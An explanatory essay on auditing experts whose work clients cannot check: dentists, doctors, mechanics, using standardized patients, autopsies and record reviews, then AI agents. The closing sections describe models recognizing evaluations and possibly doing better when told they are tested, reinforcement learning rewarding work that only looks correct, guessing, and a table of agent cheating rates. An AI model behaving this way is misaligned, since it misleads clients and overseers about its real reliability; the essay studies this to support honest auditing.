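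The review site Yelp uses software to pick out the reviews it considers reliable. In Berlin, these made up only 23 percent of the total. Shops with good reviews in this group tended to charge less, while those with good reviews among the rest tended to charge more, as one would expect if dishonest shops were buying or writing their own reviews. A client who relies on the star average alone could therefore end up at one of the worse shops.

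### How much of this is fraud

In the taxi and computer experiments, researchers could compare how experts treated different customers. The best-known result from the Swiss dentists is a single rate, which is harder to interpret. Gottschalk and colleagues sent one man with the same X-ray to 180 randomly selected dentists. He had decay that had not gone beyond the enamel. Swiss guidelines recommend brushing such a tooth and checking it again in a year, according to The Journalist's Resource. Four dentists who worked with the researchers agreed that he needed no filling.

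Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28 percent, recommended treatment anyway, at an average cost of 535 francs. They proposed between one and six fillings, and their estimates named 13 different teeth. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that the study counts all these recommendations as fraudulent. Yet a dentist can misread an X-ray or sincerely prefer to treat decay early. That preference doesn't easily explain the 13 teeth, since a cautious dentist would presumably fill the one with the decay. It's more likely that the dentists made poor diagnoses or invented problems, but we can't tell from the 28 percent figure how many did each.

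Other results suggest that money is part of the explanation. Each extra day of waiting for the next available appointment lowered the chance of a needless recommendation by more than one percentage point. This fits Dulleck and Kerschbamer's advice to choose an expert with a long queue, although better dentists may have longer queues because more patients want to see them. The number of dentists in the area made no significant difference.

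The patient wore a suit on some visits and a hoodie and sneakers on others. The published version of *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020) confirms that, on standard visits, dentists recommended needless treatment significantly less often when he looked wealthier. Perhaps they expected a wealthier patient to be better informed or more likely to complain. On other visits, he told the dentist that he had also sent his X-ray to an online service for an opinion, but this made no significant difference overall.

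Computer shops make mistakes even on simple jobs. Three of the 119 German shops that received a laptop declared it beyond repair, though it only needed its memory pushed back in. Two of the three provided no service, so incompetence seems a more likely explanation than greed. Incompetence is harder to rule out in car repair, where Schneider's undercover study found a great deal of wrong work but could not rule it out.

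The researchers chose most of these jobs because the right answer was easy to establish, so the rates may not apply to surgery or legal advice, where honest experts make more mistakes and dishonest ones can more easily pass off fraud as a matter of judgment. The experiments also provide little evidence about undertreatment, because a passenger notices if the taxi stops short of the destination and a laptop owner notices if the screen stays black. Gottschalk and colleagues ruled out a similar test of undertreatment in dentistry because it would have been unethical to leave their patient without treatment he needed. Medical researchers avoid this problem by using standardized patients, trained actors who present the symptoms of an illness they don't have.

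## Measuring errors that clients never notice

An expert's complaint file leaves out most of the expert's mistakes. Clients complain only if they notice that something went wrong and blame the expert rather than bad luck. Overtreated clients rarely notice anything wrong, because their problem has been solved.

Even people who suffer serious harm seldom take action. The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined the records of about 30,000 patients who stayed in New York hospitals in 1984. Its reviewers found that negligent care had injured 280 of them, and only eight of those 280 had filed a malpractice claim. Suing takes much more effort than complaining, so a count of complaints would probably have revealed more cases. But a hospital that judged its care by its lawsuits would have missed nearly all of the negligence.

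Wrong treatment can even make a client feel better. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017) point out that fluoroquinolones, a group of antibiotics, tend to mask tuberculosis. A patient who takes them for a cough may be grateful to the doctor while the disease continues.

Someone other than the client has to know the right answer to measure errors like these. Medical researchers have measured them by sending doctors patients whose illness the researchers had chosen, by performing autopsies, and by asking other doctors to review the records.

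### Patients with a known illness

In an ordinary medical record, the doctor's own diagnosis is often the only evidence of what was wrong with the patient. *Simulated patients and their reality* explains that if this diagnosis is mistaken, researchers have nothing to compare the treatment with. Standardized patients solve this problem because the researchers wrote the case and know what the doctor should have done.

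*In urban and rural India, a standardized patient study* (Das, Holla and colleagues, 2012) used the method to measure the quality of primary care. According to the World Bank, the researchers trained 22 actors for 150 hours each and sent them to 305 providers in Delhi and rural Madhya Pradesh. The actors described unstable angina (chest pain that can precede a heart attack), asthma, or dysentery in a child who was at home. All three illnesses had established treatment protocols, and an actor could describe them convincingly without visible symptoms.

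In the rural sample, 67 percent of providers had no medical qualification. HealthWorks Collective reports that visits there averaged 3.6 minutes. Providers followed the correct treatment protocol 30 percent of the time and gave unnecessary or harmful treatment 42 percent of the time. Trained and untrained providers were equally likely to miss the diagnosis or the correct treatment.

A doctor can undertreat and overtreat a patient in the same visit. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from Nairobi in which the doctor mistook a heart attack for pneumonia. The patient received unnecessary antibiotics but not the aspirin he needed. Kwan and colleagues consider standardized patients the only current method that reliably measures both undertreatment and overtreatment.

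The method also makes comparisons between doctors fairer. Very sick patients may seek out the best doctors, whose results then look worse than they should, but an actor describes the same symptoms to every doctor. In a 2016 study, Jishnu Das and three co-authors sent actors to the same Indian doctors in their public clinics and their private practices. The doctors did better on every measure of quality in their private practices. Their training was the same in both places, so it can't explain the difference. An audit of the public clinics alone would have underestimated what these doctors could do.

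### What doctors know and what they do

Researchers can find out whether a doctor who makes a mistake knew better by presenting the same case again, this time openly as a test. In the study by Sylvia and colleagues, actors made 274 visits to clinics and hospitals in rural China and complained of a fever and a cough that wasn't getting better. If the doctor asked the right questions, the actors also mentioned night sweats and weight loss, which are classic signs of tuberculosis. The standard was lenient, since a doctor passed by ordering a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or by referring the patient to someone else, even if the doctor also prescribed useless drugs.

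Only 41 percent of the visits met this standard. In the open test, the success rate was about 86 percent, 45 percentage points higher. So if the test measured knowledge accurately, ignorance explains at most 14 of the 59 failures in every 100 visits. In the other 45, the doctor knew what to do but didn't do it. Researchers call this difference the *know-do gap*.

*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) found a similar gap among 340 practitioners in the Indian state of Bihar, 80 percent of whom had no medical degree. For a child with diarrhoea, 20.9 percent prescribed potentially harmful treatment in the open test, compared with 71.9 percent of those visited by an actor. The 20.9 percent figure makes the test results look better than they were, because another 68.8 percent prescribed oral rehydration salts, the correct treatment, but added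 treatments the child didn't need. Only 3.5 percent gave the salts and nothing unnecessary in the test, and nobody did so for the actors.

Experts don't always report accurately what they did, so asking them can't replace watching them. At the end of the diarrhoea test, 12.6 percent of practitioners said they hadn't prescribed an antibiotic when they had.

The size of the know-do gap affects which remedy is worth paying for. The South First's *Why do Indian doctors keep prescribing antibiotics when they know they shouldn't?* (2025) describes a study in which actors visited 2,282 private providers in Bihar and Karnataka on behalf of a child with diarrhoea. Seventy percent prescribed antibiotics when there was no medical need. About half knew that antibiotics were wrong for such a case, but 62 percent of those who knew prescribed them anyway.

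Providers who knew antibiotics were unnecessary wrote 31 of the 70 needless prescriptions per 100 visits. The half who didn't know wrote the other 39, so about 78 percent of them prescribed antibiotics. If training made them behave like their better-informed colleagues, their rate would fall to 62 percent, which by this rough calculation would prevent about 8 needless prescriptions per 100 visits. If the providers who already knew stopped prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, that would prevent 31. The study's own estimates for these two changes were 6 and 30.

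The main reason for the gap seems to have been that providers wrongly feared losing patients who went home without strong medicine. The researchers surveyed more than 1,100 caregivers and found no preference for doctors who prescribed antibiotics. Apparently the providers had as much trouble telling what their clients valued as the clients had judging the treatment.

### Whether doctors recognize the actors

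If doctors behave better when they know someone is testing them, an actor who arouses suspicion will make care look better than it is. Doctors rarely seem to detect the actors. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, cites three reports in which doctors detected about 3 percent of them. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a study of online consultations in China, no doctor voiced any suspicion.

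Such figures leave out doctors who were suspicious but said nothing. Doctors may also be on their guard because many of these studies ask for their consent first. The providers in Sylvia and colleagues' study had agreed to a visit within the next six months. The researchers sent actors posing as tuberculosis patients to only some of the village clinics, because several fake patients at one small clinic would have been easier to spot. Any visits that doctors saw through would probably have raised the 41 percent success rate, so ordinary patients may have fared even worse.

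It is harder to tell whether other biases make doctors look better or worse. Actors tell a clear, consistent story, whereas real patients often give a confused one that can mislead a good doctor. But an actor is always a new patient on a first visit, and a doctor might do better with a familiar patient or at a follow-up. The method doesn't work for injuries or pregnancy, which an actor can't fake, and researchers haven't yet validated it for chronic illnesses that need repeated visits to the same doctor.

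### What autopsies find

An autopsy can check the diagnosis of a real patient, even one with an illness that an actor couldn't imitate. In 2003, Kaveh Shojania and colleagues pooled 53 series of autopsies from 45 studies. In the median series, 23.5 percent of autopsies revealed a major error, meaning that doctors had missed the main illness or the underlying cause of death. In 9 percent of autopsies, the error may have affected the patient's outcome.

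Diagnosis improved over the decades the studies covered. After the researchers adjusted for country, type of patient and the share of deaths that led to an autopsy, major errors fell by about 19 percent per decade and errors that may have affected the outcome by about 33 percent. These are relative declines, so a major error rate of 20 percent would fall to about 16 percent after ten years.

The adjustment for the share of deaths autopsied matters because doctors are more likely to request an autopsy when a death puzzles them. Autopsy rates vary widely between hospitals, and hospitals with higher rates tend to find errors in a smaller share of their autopsies. Shojania and colleagues used this pattern to estimate what a hospital would find if it examined every death. They estimated that a modern American hospital would find major errors in 24.4 percent of autopsies if it autopsied 5 percent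 of its deaths, but in 8.4 percent if it autopsied all of them. Together, these figures imply a major error rate of about 7.6 percent among the deaths that a hospital with a 5 percent autopsy rate doesn't examine.

That low figure depends on extrapolating to autopsy rates well above those at most hospitals. One Belgian intensive care unit autopsied 93 percent of the patients who died there and found important missed diagnoses in 26 percent of cases, although intensive care patients are harder to diagnose than most. Several studies have found that doctors have little or no ability to predict which autopsies will reveal something unexpected. If so, the cases they select may not contain many more errors than the rest, and the correction may be too large.

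Autopsies miss every error that the patient survives, including most needless operations. They have also become rare, even though they still reveal diagnostic errors (Shojania and Burton, 2008, *The vanishing nonforensic autopsy*).

### What reviewers find in medical records

Hospitals keep records on all their patients, so reviewers can look for errors among survivors too. In the Harvard study, medical records staff and nurses first screened the files for signs of trouble, and doctors then judged whether treatment had caused an injury. They found such injuries in 3.7 percent of hospital stays, and 13.6 percent of these injuries led to death.

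In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine used these rates to estimate that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year. The country had 33.6 million hospital admissions in 1997, which at the Harvard rates meant about 1.24 million injuries and 169,000 deaths. The 98,000 figure requires 58 percent of those deaths to have been preventable, and this was the weakest step in the estimate. According to *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, the original studies had neither defined a preventable injury nor formally assessed whether judgments of preventability were reliable.

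In a 2001 study described in KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had doctors review 111 deaths at seven hospitals for US veterans. The doctors rated 22.7 percent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable, similar to earlier results. But they often disagreed about which deaths these were. The reliability of their ratings was 0.34 for two reviewers, on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect consistency).

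After correcting for the scatter in the ratings, Hayward and Hofer also estimated that about 0.5 percent of the patients would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health with the best possible care. Many of the patients were so ill that better care would have gained them little time. So an audit can report 23 percent, 6 percent or 0.5 percent for the same deaths, depending on what it counts as preventable.

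A critic writing for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF 2001) replied that the 6 percent was remarkably close to the 8 percent in the Harvard study. The critic also suspected the newer reviewers of bias, since by 2001 many doctors resented the published death tolls and wanted to prove them wrong. But the similar totals don't show that either group of reviewers was right, because both may tend to see errors where there were none.

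Knowing how a case ended can create that tendency in reviewers. In a 1991 experiment, Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anesthesiologists descriptions of cases in which patients were harmed. Some reviewers read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, with everything else the same. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers' ratings that were "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points. Nearly all reviews of deaths are open to this bias, because the reviewers know that the patient died.

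Records can also mislead. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) observe in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* that important differences between doctors don't always show up in their notes. They sent actors posing as patients to 22 New Jersey practices, partly to check whether the notes matched what happened during the visits.

More recent estimates vary. In a study of 2,428 patients who died in American hospitals or were moved to intensive care, Auerbach and colleagues (2024) found a diagnostic error in 23 percent of cases. They judged that an error had contributed to 6.6 percent of the deaths. Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023) combined error rates for individual diseases with the number of people who have them. They estimated that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to just over a million.

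### What a clean audit can rule out

A client who checks a sample of an expert's work faces the same problems. Suppose an auditor picks 150 finished jobs at random, examines them thoroughly and finds no errors. If the expert's true error rate were 2 percent, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.98 to the power of 150, or 4.8 percent. The client can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than 2 percent. At that rate, a client who delegates 10,000 jobs a year could still receive 200 faulty ones.

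If a sample of this size or larger contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of jobs checked gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. An auditor needs 300 clean jobs to rule out an error rate above 1 percent, and 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1 percent. Auditing is therefore a poor way to show that rare disasters won't happen.

The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor catches only 60 percent of them, finding none in a sample of 150 rules out only error rates above about 3.3 percent.

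### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers also flag work that was sound. Suppose they flag 20 percent of jobs, and that they catch 60 percent of real errors but also flag 5 percent of sound work. If *p* is the true error rate, then

0.60 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*) = 0.20

and *p* is 0.15 divided by 0.55, or about 27 percent. Of every 100 jobs, 27 are wrong, and the reviewers catch 16 of these. They miss the other 11 and flag about 4 of the 73 sound jobs. A client who trusted the reviewers would believe that the 80 jobs they passed were all fine, when about one in seven was wrong.

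The answer depends a lot on how good the reviewers are, even though they flag 20 percent of jobs in every row of this table.

| Real errors caught | Sound work wrongly flagged | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 43% |
| 60% | 5% | 27% |
| 80% | 5% | 20% |
| 60% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 15% | 11% |

When errors are rare, most of the work that reviewers flag may be sound. If only 1 percent of jobs were wrong, the reviewers in the example would still flag 5.6 percent, and nearly nine in ten of those would be sound. Reviewers of hospital deaths could therefore judge about 6 percent preventable even if very few were. We don't know how often those reviewers raised false alarms, so this is only a possibility, but it shows why similar totals in different studies prove little.

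To estimate how good the reviewers are, a client can mix in some jobs with known errors and some known to be sound. The known errors should be as subtle as real ones. If they are too easy to find, the reviewers will appear to catch more errors than they do, and the correction for missed errors will be too small, making the expert look better than he is.

### Auditing an AI agent

A client who gives an AI agent many similar jobs can adapt all of these methods. Some are easier to use on an agent than on a doctor, because an agent that keeps no memory between sessions can take the same case a hundred times without detecting the repetition.

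For AI agents, planted tasks can take the place of standardized patients. To audit a security reviewer, a client could restore some security holes that programmers have since fixed in old code, and submit it along with code that specialists have already checked closely. The client can then count how many restored holes the agent misses and how many false alarms it raises on the checked code. For tax opinions, the client could use questions that a court or tax authority has already decided. The decisions should be more recent than the agent's training data, and the agent shouldn't be able to look them up, or the test may measure memory or search rather than judgment.

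An agent may recognize a planted task. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether AI models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people, and models have become far more capable since then. Planted tasks should therefore come from the client's own past work, with its usual untidy files and vague instructions, and should reach the agent in the same way as real ones.

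The client can also use the comparison that revealed the know-do gap, by giving the agent each planted task twice and saying it is a test only one of those times. If the agent does better when told, its test results probably overstate the quality of its ordinary work. Equally good results are reassuring but not conclusive, because the agent may have recognized the unannounced test.

Planted tasks cover only problems that somebody has already solved. For the rest, the client can pick real jobs at random and pay a specialist to redo them from the original materials. The specialist shouldn't see the agent's answer until they have finished their own, since a plausible answer can lead a reader to overlook what is missing. When the two versions differ, either could be wrong, so a third person should compare them without knowing which came from the agent.

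OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compared the work of AI models with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Experienced members of each occupation judged pairs of documents, spreadsheets and other products without knowing which a model had made. The scores for individual models are well out of date, but the graders' reliability is still relevant. Pairs of graders agreed only about 71 percent of the time. Choosing the better of two products doesn't show whether either contains a serious mistake. The software maintainers in METR's study came closer to an audit because they decided whether they would accept each patch.

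Some errors come to light only later, when an intruder exploits a security hole or a tax authority rejects a position. The client should keep the agent's original work so that a reviewer can return to it. These cases, like autopsied deaths, are not a random sample, because tax authorities tend to examine returns that look risky and attackers look for valuable targets. To estimate an error rate, the client also needs to reopen some randomly chosen old jobs. A reviewer judging whether the agent should have avoided a mistake should see only what the agent could have known at the time, not how the case ended.

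An audit also goes out of date when the provider changes the model. A doctor's habits change slowly, but a provider can replace the model behind a product overnight and keep the name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 percent in March 2023 to 51 percent in June. Clients can ask the provider for a fixed version and notice of changes, and regularly rerun a private set of planted tasks.

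A small set of tasks will reveal only large changes. Suppose an agent normally fails 10 percent of the time and the client reruns 50 tasks each month, treating ten or more failures as a warning. Chance would trigger a false warning about once in 40 months. But if the agent's failure rate doubled to 20 percent, the client would get a warning in only about 56 percent of months. Comparing each answer with the previous month's would help, because it would show which ones had changed.

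Finally, a client needs to know how reliably an agent succeeds, which a single success on each task doesn't show. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, and they could solve every group at least some of the time. But they averaged only 86 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

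Random errors alone would produce part of that drop. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, and fails at random, gives four right answers in a row only 89 percent of the time. On jobs with 20 steps that all have to be right, the same model will get at least one step wrong 46 percent of the time.

These error rates don't carry over directly to professional work, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that had already tripped up at least one of five earlier models, and each question needed a single answer rather than a long series of actions. The failures were concentrated in questions that depended on visual perception, which accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. A client whose agent reads scanned invoices or wiring diagrams should therefore plant visual tasks like these and run each one several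 times with small changes.

Running an agent several times on the same task costs little and exposes random errors, because the answers will differ, but it won't reveal systematic errors. An agent that misunderstands a tax rule may give the same wrong answer every time, and the client will find out only by comparing it with a known answer or a specialist's work.

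## Telling an honest mistake from fraud

For *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, Schneider (2012) took a test car to repair shops undercover and found that mechanics often missed faults it had and often proposed repairs it didn't need. Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, report that the study found an undertreatment rate of around 75 percent.

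A garage that overlooks a real fault loses the chance to charge for fixing it, so greed doesn't easily explain the missed faults. Greed better explains the needless repairs, though a mechanic who can't find the fault may also replace a healthy part in good faith.

Schneider also had some undercover customers appear to be passing through and others appear likely to bring the car back. A garage that cheats has a reason to treat likely repeat customers better, while an incompetent garage can't improve its work for them. The prospect of repeat business made no significant difference. That fits incompetence, but a garage might also cheat its regular customers if it expects them never to notice.

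Officials who investigated car repair also found both problems. *Automobile Repair* (1980), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, blamed both a shortage of skilled mechanics and questionable business practices. According to Insurance Journal (2002), a 1994 report by California's state regulator concluded that 95 percent of body shops lacked the competence and trained technicians to make reliable repairs, and that 40 percent of repairs involved fraud. In a later program, inspectors examined 507 repaired cars and found evidence of fraud in 217, mostly charges for parts the shop hadn't used or labor it hadn't performed.

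### What counts as evidence

Billing for parts that were never used is easy to identify as fraud, since a shop can hardly do it by misjudging the damage. A needless or inadequate repair is harder to classify because it could be an honest mistake, and most of the evidence either way comes from patterns across many jobs.

One possible sign of fraud is that an expert's errors mostly favor the expert. An honest garage that follows its diagnoses, and gets 70 percent of them right, will overtreat about 30 percent of the cars with minor faults and undertreat about 30 percent of those with major ones. If a garage instead overtreats 60 percent of the cars with minor faults and undertreats almost none of those with major ones, its errors raise its income. This pattern is grounds for suspicion but not much more, because a garage that is merely cautious would produce it too.

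Errors are stronger evidence of fraud if they change when the expert stands to gain more from them, as with the taxi drivers and computer shops. Rasch and Waibel used the German Automobile Association's checks of garages and found that garages had a stronger incentive to overcharge if they were in financial difficulty or cared little about their reputation, and a weaker one if they were competent. If so, incompetence and dishonesty tend to occur in the same shops, and a client who discovers one has some reason to suspect the other.

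To separate greed from kindness, researchers need to vary the expert's own profit, as Lu did by comparing Chinese doctors who received a share of drug sales with doctors who didn't. Varying the client's insurance is different. Insured clients often get more work, but this can come from kindness. In a model by Balafoutas and colleagues, where prices are fixed and clients can verify the work, insurance has no effect on a completely selfish expert, whose profit stays the same. Experts who care about their clients recommend the expensive service more often, because it is sure to work and the client no longer pays for it. The model leaves out overcharging, so it is no excuse for the computer shops that billed insured customers for twice as many hours.

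### How error undoes equal mark-ups

When diagnosis is always right, a selfish expert who earns the same mark-up on every repair gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. Balafoutas and colleagues show that this no longer holds once the expert can misdiagnose the problem and has to pay for failures.

Their numbers are the ones used earlier to illustrate honest error: a gasket costs the garage 20 and a cooler 60, a working car is worth 150, four cars in ten need a cooler, and the diagnosis is right 70 percent of the time. The garage also pays the owner 50 if it fits a gasket and the leak returns.

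Out of 100 cars, the garage diagnoses 54 as minor cases. Of these, 42 really are minor and 12 need a cooler. A gasket fitted after a "minor" diagnosis fails 22 percent of the time, which costs the garage an average of about 11 in compensation. If the garage charges 60 for a gasket, it earns 40 before compensation and about 29 after. After a "major" diagnosis, a gasket would fail 61 percent of the time and earn only about 10. A cooler never fails, so the garage's profit on it is certain.

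| Price of gasket and cooler | Gasket profit after a "minor" diagnosis | Gasket profit after a "major" diagnosis | Cooler profit | What a selfish garage fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 80 | 29 | 10 | 20 | Whatever the diagnosis suggests |
| 60 and 100 | 29 | 10 | 40 | Always a cooler |
| 60 and 120 | 29 | 10 | 60 | Always a cooler |

At prices of 60 and 100, the mark-ups are equal, and a selfish garage fits a cooler in every car. A garage would follow a "minor" diagnosis at these prices only if it valued a gain to the owner at more than about 63 percent of the same gain to itself. At prices of 60 and 80, a selfish garage would be tempted to undertreat if failures cost it nothing, but with the compensation payment it follows the diagnosis.

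Following the diagnosis is also the efficient choice here. It means fitting 46 coolers and 54 gaskets per 100 cars and leaving 12 cars unrepaired, so the average cost per car is

0.46 × 60 + 0.54 × 20 + 0.12 × 150 = 56.4

Fitting a cooler every time costs 60. Following the diagnosis instead saves only 3.6, and the owner gets none of it. At prices of 60 and 80, an uninsured owner comes out ahead by 68.8 on average if the garage follows the diagnosis, and by 70 if it always fits a cooler. The owner therefore has no reason to complain about overtreatment, even though it is wasteful.

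Diagnostic error also narrows the range of prices that give the garage no reason to do the wrong repair. If a gasket sells for 60, a cooler can sell for anything from 60 to 100 when diagnosis is perfect, but only for about 70 to 89 when it is 70 percent precise. The compensation for failure has to fall within limits too. With gaskets at 60 and coolers at 80, the garage would fit gaskets in all cars if the compensation were below about 33, and coolers in all of them if it were above 90. Raising the penalty for failure can therefore turn undertreatment into overtreatment.

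In the model, changing the price of a cooler could show whether a garage is cautious or greedy. An honest garage whose diagnoses are right only 60 percent of the time does best to fit a cooler in every car, whatever the prices. A selfish garage with the same poor diagnoses also fits only coolers when a gasket is priced at 60 and a cooler at 100, but it starts fitting gaskets if the price of a cooler falls to 80. An insurer that sets the rates for thousands of repairs could run this experiment, but a single car owner can't.

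### What experts did when they knew they might be wrong

*Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) tested the model on 576 students in Innsbruck, half as experts and half as clients. Some experts received perfect diagnoses, some received diagnoses that were right 70 percent of the time, and some chose how much precision to pay for. Over 24 rounds, each group faced all three price lists, and clients were fully insured in half the rounds.

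Experts followed a perfect diagnosis 76.8 percent of the time and an uncertain one 70.4 percent of the time. If they had all been selfish and always supplied the expensive service, their choices would have matched the diagnosis about 40 percent of the time. Uncertainty therefore made experts less likely to act on the diagnosis, but the drop was much smaller than it would have been if they had all been selfish.

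Prices had a larger effect. Compared with equal mark-ups, prices of 60 and 80 raised the share who followed the diagnosis by about 12 percentage points, and prices of 60 and 120 lowered it by about 8. In the earlier experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, a higher profit on the cheap service had led to widespread undertreatment, but sellers in that experiment paid nothing when the cheap service failed.

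Insurance reduced the share of experts who followed the diagnosis from 75.9 to 71.5 percent. It still made the market more efficient, because 98 percent of insured clients traded, compared with 87 percent of uninsured clients.

The experiment can't show why an expert with a "minor" diagnosis supplied the expensive service anyway. Some may have wanted the higher profit, and others may have wanted to avoid the risk of paying compensation or leaving a client's problem unsolved. Balafoutas and colleagues also suggest that uncertainty may give experts an excuse, since anyone who overtreats can say the diagnosis might have been wrong. They couldn't test this because they didn't ask the experts what they believed. Erlei and Meub cite a 2023 experiment by Tracy, Schniter and Zíka in which uncertain diagnosis had no effect on experts' dishonesty, which is some evidence against the idea.

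An honest mistake can still be partly the expert's fault if the expert chose a less precise diagnosis. When experts could choose their own precision, they could pay nothing for a diagnosis no better than a coin toss, or pay more for greater precision, up to 10 for a perfect diagnosis. Perfect diagnosis was the efficient choice, but experts chose it only 14 percent of the time. They most often chose 80 percent precision, which cost 3.6, and in 18 percent of cases they paid nothing.

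An expert who stopped at 80 percent precision saved 6.4. If he then followed the diagnosis faithfully, the extra errors cost an average of 13.6 in needless or failed work. He would have been sincere about each recommendation, but he had chosen to know less than he could have. Experts bought less precision when clients were insured. Experts who had shown, in a separate test, more concern for people better off than themselves bought more precision, which makes sense because the experts earned less than their clients.

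To judge a mistake, a client should therefore ask what the expert did to find the answer, as well as whether he believed it. A mechanic who tested the cooler under pressure and misread the gauge made a different kind of error from one who glanced at the cooler and guessed. Quick inspections may also explain some of the faults that garages missed in Schneider's study, since they save labor even if the garage loses a sale.

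### Experts of unequal ability

An expert's ability is as hard for clients to judge as their honesty. Liu and colleagues model a market in which some experts always diagnose correctly and others often don't. The outcome can be efficient or inefficient, and in some cases a larger share of able experts makes the market less efficient, so better training alone doesn't guarantee better service.

Able experts may also fail to use their advantage. Erlei and Meub describe a 2017 laboratory experiment by Tim Schneider and Kilian Bizer in which able experts invested less in diagnosis than theory predicted. The market still did better than predicted, but price competition reduced the total gains. An expert who competes on price has trouble recovering the cost of a careful diagnosis, because clients can compare prices but can't see how careful the diagnosis was.

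Erlei and Meub's own experiments test whether experts will accept help. In the first, 300 people recruited online played 25 rounds in groups of three experts and three clients. One expert in each group diagnosed correctly 75 percent of the time, and the other two did no better than chance. Clients could recognize each expert from round to round but never learned which one was more accurate.

After ten rounds, each expert could pay 10 per round to raise their precision to 90 percent. In half of the groups the payment improved the expert's own skill, and in the rest the expert rented an algorithmic decision aid and was free to ignore it. Clients could see which experts had paid, and paid 10 more for any service from them.

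Able and weak experts were about equally likely to pay for skill, but able experts were much less likely than weak ones to pay to rent the algorithm. The second experiment replicated this result and also measured what experts expected clients to conclude. The able experts who chose not to rent were mainly those who expected clients to see using the algorithm as a sign of a weak expert. The difference between able and weak experts disappeared when only one round remained after the decision and they had no future reputation to protect.

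That expectation is plausible. Erlei and Meub cite several studies in which patients and other doctors thought less of a physician who relied on a diagnostic aid.

The able experts' pride did little harm in this market. At the experiment's costs, 90 percent precision would have saved about 17 per client in needless or failed work if the expert was weak, but only about 10 if the expert was able, which is roughly what the client paid for that precision. Such pride would do more harm in a field like radiology if software caught errors that even good doctors make.

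Better diagnosis didn't make experts more honest either. Those who invested in it tended to switch to price lists that rewarded undertreatment, whereas in the German garages competence and honesty went together. A client therefore can't treat an expert's equipment as evidence of good faith, or a refusal to invest in it as evidence that the expert is incompetent or has something to hide.

### Whether AI agents only make honest mistakes

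An AI agent's errors may not all be honest, even though the agent doesn't keep the money when a client buys a needless repair. The model of the selfish garage may still apply, so clients may need to worry about more than the agent's precision.

The way developers train the models is a problem for this view. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a set of automatic tests. If the grader can't tell correct work from work that only looks correct, training reinforces both. The score can then push the model's errors in a particular direction, much as profit can push a garage's.

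Guessing is a simple example. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-five chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Training on such a test rewards the model for always guessing. If a wrong answer scored minus one, the same guess would average minus 0.6, and guessing would score better on average than "I don't know" only when the model was more than 50 percent likely to be right.

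Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both from November. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) gives 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, in October.

These rates are shares of the questions that a model couldn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first, with a guessing rate of 59 percent, would give about 24 wrong answers and decline to answer the other 16 questions, so 28 percent of its answers would be wrong. The second, with a rate of 4 percent, would give one or two wrong answers, or under 3 percent of its answers. A client who can't check the answers would be much better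 off with the second model, although both get the same number right.

Even models with extensive factual knowledge guess. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 for factual knowledge on the same test. Carbon is a stronger model overall than Argon but guesses more. These large differences among leading models suggest that developers can do a lot to increase or reduce guessing. A guess isn't necessarily a lie, since a model may fail to detect that it lacks the answer.

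Cheating on tasks is harder to excuse. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The table combines its figures with others from the same test, reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
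|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

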